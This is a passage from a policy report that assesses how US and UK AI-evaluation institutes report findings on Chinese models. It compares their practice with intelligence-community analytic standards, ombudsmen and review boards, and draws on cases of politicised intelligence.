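The center's reporting of **uncertainty** improved over the year. In May it printed an interval around V4 Pro's rating (800 ± 28) but none around the widely quoted figure of eight months. In July it printed standard errors for each benchmark and hedged its main finding. The hedge was justified because V4 Pro's lead over GLM-5.2 on PortBench was much smaller than the margin of error.

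The hedging is inconsistent, though, and a finding in a Chinese model's favour is worded more weakly in the July report's summary than in its body. In the body, GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, but in the summary it only "appears potentially more robust". The summary sentence also covers jailbreaks, where the evidence may have been thinner, so the difference could have an innocent explanation. Under ICD 203, an analyst would have had to pick one term from the scale.

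CAISI gives less attention to **alternative explanations**. A reader of the May evaluation will probably conclude that V4 Pro did worse on private tests because DeepSeek had trained for the public ones. The simple agent program could also explain the gap between public and private results. In a note to its table, CAISI attributes its own low SWE-Bench scores partly to that kind of difference, but it does not apply the point to the gap. UK AISI was franker about its own tests, writing that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open models because it had not tried to tune the set-up for them. It also acknowledged that it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

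When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and disclosed that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A prompt can evidently change scores that much even on a simple test.

The reports do worst on **explaining change**. The center got this right in December 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of censorship questions and warned readers not to compare the scores with DeepSeek's earlier ones. Later reports lack such warnings in places that need them:

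- In May 2026 CAISI did not mention that its cost finding had reversed since September.
- In July it dropped abstract reasoning, one of the fields in which V4 Pro had trailed most. The implied lag fell from eight months to six, and a reader cannot tell how much of this came from a better model and how much from the missing test.
- GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report and 24% in the Kimi K3 study six days after that report's release. The difference is nearly three times the published standard error. The testers may have run or scored the benchmark differently, but they do not explain it.

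The evidence on **independence** is fairly encouraging. The center announced that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival and that public hijacking attacks had all failed against GLM-5.2, which it would not have done if it wanted only to please Lutnick. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on its own set of narrow cyber tasks, though it found a larger lag, of almost seven months, on its longer network exercises. The two institutes work together closely, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but the British had no obvious reason to favor either country's companies.

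Outsiders still cannot tell how a report changes between completion and release. CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to its summary page (CAISI, 2026). The document carries the earlier date but includes Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so someone edited it after completion. That edit was surely harmless, but without a list of changes, readers cannot know whether it was the only one.

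### The missing censorship results

The AI Action Plan named censorship as a subject for these evaluations, and CAISI's most recent censorship results that can be compared across languages are from December 2025. In those results, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. The evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such results, and Khanna complained about this omission.

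The models still censor, so an official would be wrong to take CAISI's silence as good news. *InfoOps Bench* (July 2026) tested nineteen models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. V4 Pro complied with requests about these claims 55 percentage points less often than with requests about harmless ones. For ten of the nineteen models, the drop was less than 10 points. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's influence from them.

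The reason the censorship results disappeared is harder to infer. The June 2026 order to stop publishing cannot explain the first omission, because the V4 Pro evaluation came out a month earlier. That evaluation also left out hijacking and jailbreaks, so CAISI had not singled out censorship. The Kimi K3 study covered only cyber. The GLM-5.2 report is the most suspicious case, because CAISI had time for 21 pages and brought back the security tests but not the censorship tests.

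Outsiders cannot tell whether the reports omit censorship because CAISI lacked staff, preferred to study cyber risks, or was instructed from above to leave it out. CAISI may also be running the tests and keeping the results inside government, since the plan's phrase "as appropriate" applies to publishing and not to the research. The omission spares Chinese developers embarrassment, which fits poorly with the idea that the center simply reports whatever makes China look bad. The center could settle part of the question by stating in each report whether it had tested for censorship.

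### Publishing by country of origin

The center kept publishing assessments of Chinese models after officials reportedly stopped it from publishing its work on American ones. As in the example of the ten models above, this does not show that American models have fewer faults. It also does not cast doubt on the Chinese results, since withholding one finding does not make another false.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models include some results for American models, which appear as comparators. The GLM-5.2 report gives Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, well over twice GLM-5.2's score, so a careful reader can learn that an American model is much better at building attacks. But CAISI gives comparators only the tests it chose for the Chinese model, so these comparisons would not reveal a flaw in an American agent like the one CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent.

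The AI Action Plan's instruction and the need for developers' consent explain part of the imbalance. But American companies also release open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, and NIST's list of publications includes no report devoted to either. These models are less capable than the leading closed ones, which may be reason enough to give them low priority. Still, if CAISI published a full assessment of one, with the same hijacking, jailbreak and biology tests it gave GLM-5.2, it would be much easier to believe that what the public sees depends on access rather than nationality.

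## Have analytic standards improved intelligence?

Nobody has yet shown that ICD 203 made American intelligence more accurate. Reports that follow its standards closely seem to predict events somewhat better, though the best evidence comes from trainees. Three recent cases suggest that, under pressure from a determined leader, the standards protect the wording of an assessment better than they protect its authors or its publication.

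The official reviews cannot show whether the standards have made analysis more accurate. Each year, ODNI's reviewers grade a random sample of products from 0 to 3 on each tradecraft standard, but they skip the eighth, on accurate judgments, because accuracy is so hard to determine (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). Robert Cardillo, then head of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in 2010 that his agency's products were steadily improving against the standards. His analysts had evidently learned to follow the standards, but they may not have been right more often.

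### Do graders agree with each other?

A grade means little if another grader would have given a different one. An experiment at the University of Melbourne, published in 2019, tested how closely graders agreed. After two hours of training, 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays each graded the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They used ODNI's scale without the standard on explaining change, which didn't apply to one-off problems.

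The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in grades that comes from real differences between the reports. A value below 0.4 counts as poor and one above 0.75 as excellent.

| Number of graders averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

The standard on visual information caused much of the disagreement. Without it, three graders reached 0.76.

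An institute can use these results to work out how many graders it needs. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has a reliability of about *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.37, an institute would need seven graders to reach 0.8. Few institutes could spare seven people who didn't write the report to grade each one, but the ten members of the international network could lend each other graders. Relying on a single grader would also be a mistake because an official who disliked a report could look for a harsh one.

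The graders complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking. A report could earn marks for separating facts from assumptions under headings, even if it did so badly. A report that explained a probability wrongly could score lower than one that did not explain it. Someone grading a model evaluation this way would give credit for a confidence interval and miss the weak elicitation behind the score, so at least one grader should know enough to read the transcripts. The Defense Intelligence Agency picks graders from a different division, which would be risky for technical tests because those graders may not know the subject.

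Real assessments are probably harder to grade than these self-contained problems, and graders who agree with each other can still be wrong about which report is better.

### Do better-graded reports make better predictions?

Manger and van der Weide (2025) tested this directly in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*. They took 105 reports that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces had written about real security questions and scored each from 0 to 21 on seven of the nine standards. Then they searched news archives to see whether the predicted events had happened.

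They measured error with the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A trainee who gave an event a 75% chance would score 0.06 if it happened and 0.56 if it did not.

Reports with higher grades tended to have lower errors, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Squaring that figure suggests the grades account for about 13% of the variation in error rankings. Roughly a quarter of the successful predictions came from reports with poor grades.

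The link between meeting the standards and forecasting accurately may not be causal, because a talented trainee may both write more carefully and forecast better. Four of the seven standards had no significant relationship with forecast error: sourcing, separating evidence from assumptions, analysing alternatives, and relevance to the customer. Evaluation institutes should not drop the sourcing standard on this basis, because the model version they test and the access they get can directly change the model's score.

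Mandel and Tetlock are more critical in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018). ICD 203 directs analysts to use techniques meant to reduce bias, but they argue that agencies adopted these techniques because respected insiders recommended them, without testing whether they worked. In one technique, analysts list rival explanations and check each against the evidence. Mandel and Tetlock cite an experiment in which analysts trained to do this gave less coherent probabilities than untrained colleagues. They also worry that constant warnings about overconfidence will make analysts too doubtful.

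Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts recorded numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and 94% of their forecasts fell on the correct side of 50%. But they were underconfident, especially about the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Making the probabilities more extreme afterwards, for example by changing 75% to 90%, corrected much of this. The average gap between the stated probabilities and what happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, though a correction fitted to old forecasts may do less well on new ones.

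The study did not test ICD 203, which does not apply to Canada, and it had no comparison group. Tetlock and Mellers replied in *Judging political judgment* (2014) that many of the questions may have been easy, since 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and over half had almost no error. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study of 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, Mandel and Barnes again found good accuracy and underconfidence. They found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results.

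Evaluation institutes could keep a similar record. Suppose UK AISI gave a 70% chance that some open-weight model would match a closed model's cyber score within six months. After 50 such forecasts, it would have a fair idea of whether events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The forecasts would have to be specific enough to score, since about a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numerical probabilities were too vague.

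Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments in 1951. According to Riehle, the committee counted 25 as correct, 3 as incorrect and 8 as not yet proved incorrect, and admitted to wording some judgments "somewhat equivocally". It had also failed to foresee the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion, which a tally of published judgments would not reveal. Similarly, a tally of an AI evaluation institute's findings would not account for tests that were never run.

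### Words or numbers?

Words for likelihood can mislead, as Sherman Kent discovered when he asked his colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in a 1951 estimate. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the broader ranges that common verbal probability terms stand for, including the terms recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

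Using a word instead of a number may reduce accuracy only slightly on any one forecast. ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. If an analyst correctly puts an event at 78% and the reader assumes the middle of the range, 67.5%, the expected Brier score, which measures error, rises by (0.78 − 0.675)², or 0.011. The expected score would be 0.17 even if the reader knew the exact figure, so the increase is about 6%.

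A misunderstanding can do far more harm. An earlier draft of the paper, *Value of Precision* (2017), gives the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which military planners thought had about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

An evaluation institute's scores are already numbers, but the written explanation of what they mean can be vague. Printing a probability beside each term for likelihood would help. But a reader could mistake "a 35% chance that this model will help someone carry out a serious attack" for a test result, so the institute should label it as a judgment.

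### The Tren de Aragua assessment, 2025

In January 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, asked the intelligence agencies whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request as a National Security Council official, recalls that it matched almost word for word the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. That law would let the administration deport alleged gang members with little legal process.

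The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who combine the views of all the agencies, answered in late February that the government did not control the gang. Trump invoked the law on 15 March anyway, and five days later the New York Times reported the council's finding.

In *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, Emily Harding, a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses press reports to reconstruct what happened next. On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment by the end of the week. Kent wrote that sending gang members was the act of a hostile nation "even if" Venezuela's government was not directing them. This was an argument about what counts as hostile and did not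 contradict the finding. On 3 April he reportedly asked for "some rewriting" so that the document would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president.

The council's second memo, dated 7 April, reached the same conclusion with more context. It largely did what ICD 203 requires. It gave evidence, such as Venezuelan police operations against the gang, and included a half-page explanation of how the sources were weighed. It also listed what would change its conclusion and included a dissent from the FBI, which believed detained migrants' claims that some officials had helped gang members migrate. Most agencies thought the detainees had a reason to lie.

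In May, about a week after the memo became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Nextgov's *US spy chief fires heads of intelligence body* quotes Gabbard's deputy chief of staff, who said the two were "Biden holdovers" and had "politicized intelligence". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that Gabbard was punishing them for a politically inconvenient report.

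Harding considers several of these steps normal. The council usually takes about a month over such a memo, dissents are common, and policymakers often ask analysts to revisit a conclusion. Kent might have wanted the council to consider new interviews with migrants. Pressure for a particular answer would not be normal, and Harding calls the link to the president's political interests a likely "huge red flag". She cautions that leaked emails show only part of what happened, and ODNI dismissed the press account of them as "false and fabricated". Still, the passages she quotes are about common sense and political damage and don't mention new interviews. She finds the accusation against Collins and his deputy "extremely difficult to believe".

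The finding survived, but the two people responsible for it lost their jobs. The public learned of it through a leak and then a freedom of information request by a press charity, not through the analytic standards. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that Gabbard's acting successor, Bill Pulte, later dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. Different people will write the next memo of this kind, and they will know what happened to the previous authors.

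### What the CIA found wrong with the 2016 Russia assessment

The administration says it is correcting politicisation by its predecessors. Its strongest example is the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which the agencies produced in the last weeks of the Obama administration.

John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, had the agency's analysts review that work in 2025. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) concentrates on one judgment, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Trump win. The reviewers found real faults:

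- The main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to agree it with other agencies.
- Just before the only meeting to coordinate the draft, the CIA director, John Brennan, told his staff that agency heads already agreed on Russia's intent.
- The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in the judgment, although it relied mainly on one report. The authors left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent.
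- Agency heads added a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump. The authors objected that it failed even basic tradecraft standards.

ICD 203 had been in force for nine years by then, and the analysts used its principles to argue against their superiors. The two CIA leaders responsible for Russia also asked Brennan to remove the disputed judgment because the evidence for it was weak and it was unnecessary to the paper. Brennan had the final say and kept it in.

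The standards did, however, let readers see that the agencies disagreed. Analysts at the National Security Agency would not accept "high confidence" in the judgment, so the paper presented it separately from better-supported ones and recorded that agency's confidence as moderate. The reviewers also found much of the paper's tradecraft robust and called the overall assessment "defensible". The officers who drafted it consistently said that they had not felt pressed to reach particular conclusions.

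When Ratcliffe released the review, he said that agency heads had "created a politically charged environment" (quoted in CIA (2025)). He listed the faults in his announcement but left out the favourable verdict, although he linked to the full text. Curlee replies that the Senate Intelligence Committee had already examined the assessment and endorsed it with support from both parties. Both positions can be right, since a sound assessment can contain one overconfident judgment.

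CIA analysts usually review their own work on controversial subjects, but officers told the reviewers that nobody did so in this case because it was too politically sensitive. An evaluation institute could avoid this by reviewing every major report as a matter of routine, so that no one has to propose reopening an awkward one.

### Nineteen products retracted or revised

On 20 February 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the "retraction or substantive revision" of 19 CIA products (CIA 2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a politically appointed panel, had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade. An internal review led by Ratcliffe's deputy agreed that the products fell short of analytic standards and were not politically independent.

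The agency released redacted versions of three of the 19 retracted reports, which cover pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East (2015), shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020) and women's role in white extremist recruitment (2021). Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, notes that one came from each of the last three administrations, including Trump's first, so Ratcliffe was not retracting only work done under Democrats. Curlee writes that all 19 were on "woke" topics, but the agency did not identify the other 16 when it announced the retractions.

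Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. He said he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence", a complaint about usefulness rather than bias. Warner objected that the board was "not a substitute for the independent analytic judgment of the CIA", according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026). Several former intelligence officials who read the three reports also questioned the grounds for withdrawing them, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*.

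Some of the 19 reports may have been poor work, but the announcement gives no grades and does not match any report to a particular fault. *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes ODNI's own stricter procedure, in which two raters agree on a grade for each standard and should justify it in writing, and a third checks their work. If the CIA had published such comments on the three reports, outsiders could have judged whether the problem was bias or the subject. The announcement also borrows ICD 203's wording on independence from a "particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint", but presents this independence as one of "the President's expectations".

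A minister could use the same method to withdraw an old evaluation of a domestic AI model. To make that harder, an institute could require anyone retracting a report to name the standard it failed and include the graders' comments. The institute could also keep the original online, marked as withdrawn.

### Whom do the standards bind?

Curlee concludes that ICD 203 binds analysts "but not the leadership that buries the work". The record under presidents of both parties mostly supports her. Analysts could cite the directive against Brennan, Gabbard or Ratcliffe, but they could not use it to stop a director from adding weak material, dismissing an author or withdrawing a report. The ombudsman who hears their complaints works for the same leadership.

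Standards also help readers recognize finished analysis, a benefit that Curlee's conclusion omits but her article illustrates. In July 2026 the White House released a CIA note claiming that the Chinese Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat Trump. Curlee noticed that it had no date, authoring office, description of sources or terms of likelihood. A more equivocal CIA note on Venezuela, released at the same time, had all of these, so anyone who knows the standards can see that only the Venezuela note looks like finished analysis. If an evaluation institute always stated the model version, the terms of access, the interval and its confidence, readers could similarly tell its findings from a minister's summary of them.

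They could do this only with released documents. Even if CAISI had adopted ICD 203 in full, it would still have had to obey the June 2026 instruction to stop publishing.

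## What can an ombudsman or a review board do?

An ombudsman can hear an analyst's complaint in confidence, find out what happened and report it in writing, but cannot make anyone change a finding. In two well-documented American cases, one handled by an ombudsman and the other by an inspector general, each inquiry ended long after readers had used the disputed intelligence. Review boards vary more, and their value depends mostly on who appoints their members and whether they see drafts or only finished reports.

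### The intelligence ombudsman's powers

Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) an analytic ombudsman, a senior executive who cannot hold any other post there. Analysts can complain to the ombudsman about bias, political pressure or poor tradecraft. ODNI analysts can do so directly, but analysts at other agencies, such as the CIA, must first use their agency's own procedure unless they believe it would not keep the complaint confidential.

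The ombudsman can advise, arbitrate, recommend a remedy and open an inquiry. The directive does not give the ombudsman power to order a change, delay a report or discipline a manager, and it does not oblige anyone to answer the ombudsman's questions. It requires the ombudsman to follow a professional code based on independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. Informality may encourage a nervous analyst to come forward, but it is poorly suited to an inquiry that could end by accusing a senior official of breaking the law.

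Confidentiality under the directive does not cover "significant misconduct" or violations of law or ethics. An analyst who reports that a manager ordered a false number is describing such misconduct, so the promise of confidentiality is weakest for the most serious complaints. The directive does not specify whether the analyst's name would stay secret then.

The ombudsman reports to ODNI's Deputy Director for Mission Integration, who oversees the National Intelligence Council and the president's daily briefing. A complaint about either would therefore concern the ombudsman's boss. Curlee calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator".

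Many intelligence analysts do not know what their agency's ombudsman does. In a 2021–22 ODNI survey across the intelligence agencies, 63% of respondents knew what their own ombudsman did, and 88% of those knew how to make contact. Only about 55% of respondents could therefore have gone to the ombudsman without asking someone first.

### Is the post still filled?

The post of analytic ombudsman probably still exists, but it is unclear whether anyone holds it. An organisation chart from ODNI (2025), dated 27 May, includes the post but no name. Three months later the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts that would reduce ODNI's staff from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025).

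Curlee and Feinberg write that in June 2026 Bill Pulte, then the acting director, fired the head of Mission Integration, who was the ombudsman's superior. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a senior official whom the office had put on leave, presumably the same person. Both of Curlee's July articles refer to the ombudsman in the present tense. Jay Clayton has been director since 3 August, according to ODNI's *Leadership*, so filling any vacancy is now up to him.

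### The 2021 report on election threats

In 2020, analysts who studied foreign threats to that year's presidential election complained to the ombudsmen of three agencies that officials were delaying or distorting their work. The ombudsmen took the matter to Zulauf, who was then the ombudsman at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and in October the Senate Intelligence Committee also asked him for a review. Zulauf (2021) recalls in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that almost all the analysts who spoke to him had first asked their managers for help, without success.

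His report, dated 6 January 2021, found politicisation "from above and below". The acting director, Richard Grenell, had delayed a May 2020 memo for weeks, and it came out with edits that appeared politically motivated. His successor, John Ratcliffe, insisted on putting material about China into an August assessment, although he knew the analysts disagreed. Some China analysts were reluctant to see their work go forward because they disliked the policies it might support, which would break the same standard.

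Ratcliffe replied that he had based his view on the intelligence, and that a leader does not politicise an assessment by asking questions about it. Zulauf accepted that a director may reach his own conclusion if the evidence supports it. But the August document was supposed to give the agencies' view, and analysts considered the final version an outrageous misrepresentation of their views.

Zulauf and his deputy, Christie Rapetti, told Ratcliffe in person that he had violated the law. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Instead, Ratcliffe sent the report out unchanged and accepted its recommendations. The next director, Avril Haines, accepted its findings, and her office added lessons on politicisation to its training for new analysts.

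By then the election was two months past, so the report could not help anyone who had relied on the 2020 assessments to vote or make policy. Zulauf also never interviewed Grenell or the aides who had left with him, because his authority no longer covered them. And he depended on the goodwill of Ratcliffe, whom he was accusing. Ratcliffe may have behaved well because he respected the process, but he also had only two weeks left in the job.

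### Central Command, 2015–2017

On 28 May 2015 an analyst at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, filed a complaint with the Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general, alleging that intelligence leaders were altering assessments to make the war against Islamic State look more successful. An inspector general investigates wrongdoing inside a government body and has more staff and legal authority than an ombudsman.

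That autumn, 125 of the command's analysts and managers answered ODNI's annual survey on objectivity. Over half of the analysts thought the command's procedures hampered objective analysis, and 40% said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. Of the 71 written comments, 32 directly alleged that intelligence was distorted to fit a positive story. The House Joint Task Force (2016), three Republican members of Congress who investigated the affair, found that leaders received these results in December 2015 but took no demonstrable steps to improve matters, and that some challenged the survey instead.

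The task force concluded that the command's assessments were consistently more optimistic than other agencies' and usually more optimistic than events justified. It did not suggest that the White House had tried to manipulate them (Los Angeles Times, *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State*, 2016). Some of its evidence was thin. It interviewed only five of the command's analysts at length, and the Pentagon insisted on having officials in the room. Four more declined to talk, possibly for fear of reprisals.

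The Pentagon's inspector general had far more resources. Fine (2017), in *Report of Investigation on Allegations Related to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products*, told Congress that more than 30 of his staff had interviewed 120 witnesses and collected over 17 million files. They found no falsified intelligence and no systematic or intentional distortion. Nor did they conclude that anyone had committed misconduct, according to the report as quoted by The Washington Times (2017). But almost half of the analysts who gave them an opinion believed that someone was skewing the intelligence, for example by demanding more proof for bad news. Fine blamed poor communication for much of this and made 29 recommendations. The command's new leader said he was acting on them, as quoted in Garamone's *DoD Investigation Clears Central Command Intelligence Leaders*.

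The two investigations conflict less than they appear to, because the task force mainly examined whether the assessments were too optimistic, and Fine mainly examined whether anyone had intended them to be. Indirect politicisation can produce overly optimistic assessments without any provable intent. Fine's evidence is better, but his report came out 20 months after the complaint, when the assessments were one to three years old.

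One of his methods would suit an evaluation institute. His team randomly sampled 140 intelligence products and classified each edit between first draft and final version by whether it made Islamic State look weaker or stronger. They found no statistically significant difference between the two over the whole period, though in one four-month stretch more of the edits made the group look weaker.

Suppose an institute's final report differs from the draft in ten places that affect how dangerous a model looks, and nine of the changes make it look safer. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 2% of the time. The split would justify questions but not an accusation, because good editors often cut overstatement. If edits regularly made domestic models look safer and foreign ones more dangerous, good editing would be a much less likely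 explanation.

### What different reviewers can see

ODNI's graders also examined the 2020 election assessments and found no evidence of lost objectivity or politicisation. Zulauf found both, because he read emails and interviewed the people involved. A finished text can meet every standard even if someone delayed it for a month or removed an inconvenient paragraph.

| Reviewer | Sees | Can do | Main weakness |
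|---|---|---|---|
| Internal graders | Finished reports | Score them against the standards | Miss pressure that left no trace in the text |
| Peer reviewers | Drafts | Ask for changes and record a dissent | Their own employers can lean on them |
| Inspector general | Records and witnesses | Investigate, recommend and report to Congress | Slow |
| Outside expert panel | Whatever the law or the institute provides | Advise, and sometimes raise an alarm | Depends on who picks the members |

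Peer reviewers who can record a dissent are the quickest of these, because their objection appears in the report itself. But in October 2020, when two senior officers drafted a memo with an alternative view of China's election activities, CIA managers pressed colleagues to withdraw their support for it. The memo came out anyway, but some of those colleagues were on loan from the CIA and would have to go back to work for the same managers. An AI institute should therefore avoid borrowing reviewers from a ministry or developer with a stake in the result. A reviewer from another country's institute would be harder to threaten, though a friendly government might still ask for discretion.

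**Outside panels** can be as political as the officials they advise. The board that picked out the 19 CIA reports was outside the agency, but its members were political appointees, as *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) emphasised.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act includes rules against this problem. It creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, and the Commission's implementing rules allow up to 60 members. Each member must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone.

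If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, it can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" on its own initiative, giving its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, after informing the board of member state representatives. It is not obliged to do either, but a written alert would be awkward to ignore, since the Commission would have to explain its inaction if the danger proved real.

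The rules protect the panel better from companies than from the Commission, which selects the members and also runs the AI Office. Alerts are also designed to flag dangerous models, so if an official at the AI Office softened an evaluation, the panel could issue an alert about the model but would have no specific power to investigate the edit. A similar alert system would have been useful in America in June 2026, because a panel could have warned about an American model on its own initiative while the center's reports stayed unpublished.

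### When outside reviewers are accused of bias

Starting a review without being asked can draw political criticism. In August 2025, just after the Environmental Protection Agency proposed rescinding its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, America's National Academies began a fast-track review of the evidence. No federal agency had requested the review, and the House Oversight Committee complains about this in *Comer Demands National Academy of Sciences Turn Over Withheld Documents* (2026).

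In his letter to the Academies, Comer (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, accuses them of designing a biased review to help opponents of the rescission in court. He found some evidence in nearly 1,500 pages of records. Under an internal memo, the drafting panel was to exclude people whose strong public positions might look political, but he says many members had made public statements in line with the eventual findings. The Academies had also kept one scientist, Inez Fung, off the drafting panel because of possible bias, then used her as a peer reviewer.

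Comer, who refers to "climate-change dogma", is hardly neutral himself, and his letter identifies no error in the review's evidence. Fung's role may have a good explanation, because a peer reviewer comments on a draft but does not decide what it says. The Academies have refused to hand over documents about that choice, citing privilege and the First Amendment. Their former president, Marcia McNutt, has publicly denied that the organisation is biased.

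The Academies would have faced the accusation whatever they did, but they made it easier to believe. A panel that reviews AI evaluations should publish its rules on past statements and financial interests before choosing anyone, and specify whether the rules apply to reviewers as well as authors. Reviewing every major evaluation would also help, because nobody could then treat the panel's choice of subject as evidence of a motive.

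### One complaint in a small institute

Suppose an institute of 40 people plans to spend eight days eliciting a new model's cyber skills. A minister wants the result for a summit, so the manager cuts the time to three days. The model solves 30% of the tasks. The draft report compares this with 38% for the best rival, which had the full eight days, and concludes that the new model is "clearly behind". An engineer asks the manager to mention the cut. The manager replies that the summary is already too long.

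The engineer takes this to an ombudsman. The approved plan shows eight days and the computing logs show three, so the ombudsman does not have to decide whether the manager wanted a reassuring answer. If the logs also show that the rival had solved 29% of the tasks by its third day, the fair comparison is 30% with 29%, and "clearly behind" must be removed. The ombudsman could recommend an interim report with the three-day comparison and a full report after the summit.

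Keeping the engineer's name secret is harder. If only four people knew the original schedule, a manager guessing at random has a one in four chance of being right. If two of them had argued against the cut in a meeting, the chance rises to one in two. Surveys have the same problem. ODNI could remove identifying details from Central Command's 71 comments, but in a team of six, colleagues would recognise each other's complaints from their content.

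A small institute could reduce the risk by having the ombudsman interview everyone who worked on each major evaluation, whether or not anyone has complained, so that being interviewed would not identify someone as a complainant. An ombudsman shared with other laboratories or institutes would also be less likely to socialize with the manager, but would need a security clearance for classified tests.

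Speed would still be a problem, since a three-week inquiry is useless if the summit is on Friday. The director can also reject the recommendation. It would help to give the ombudsman or board one modest extra power, the right to attach a factual sentence to the report, such as "The institute planned eight days of elicitation and carried out three." The director would still control the conclusion and could refuse to publish the report, but could not publish it without the sentence.

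### Where can NIST staff complain?

If the engineer worked at CAISI, she could not use the intelligence ombudsman, because CAISI is part of NIST, which is not an intelligence agency. Her complaint would fall under NIST's scientific-integrity policy, and a May 2025 executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", changed how federal agencies enforce such policies. The order required agencies to return temporarily to the integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Joe Biden took office. It also required each agency head to put a "senior appointee" in charge of alleged violations, meaning either a presidential appointee or a senior executive from outside the career civil service.

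The order's principles would support her. It requires federal science to be transparent and to communicate error and uncertainty, and a report that hid the cut from eight days to three would do neither. It also directs agencies to make room for dissenting views. But a political appointee, probably chosen by the commerce secretary, would be responsible for the process for deciding whether she was right. That process can also lead to corrections of scientific information and disciplinary referrals, so an administration could use it against an author whose finding it disliked. Supporters can fairly answer that an appointee is accountable to an elected president, but that accountability offers little protection if the complaint is about pressure from the president's own officials.

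Appealing up the ordinary chain of command might not help either. In November 2026 NIST's director was also running the center, so an appeal from the center's head to NIST's director would have gone to the same person.

She would have two better routes outside NIST. One is the Commerce Department's inspector general. The other is federal law, which since 2012 has protected employees who disclose efforts to distort or suppress research, if they reasonably believe those efforts involve something like an abuse of authority or a substantial danger to public safety. Losing five days of testing might not meet that standard, but hiding a model's ability to help make a biological weapon very likely would.

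Her British counterpart would have a clearer way to complain. Staff at UK AISI are civil servants, and if their department does not deal properly with a complaint under the Civil Service Code, they can take it to the Civil Service Commission, which is independent of ministers but, like the American ombudsman, can only make recommendations.

### Would an inspector general's protections help?

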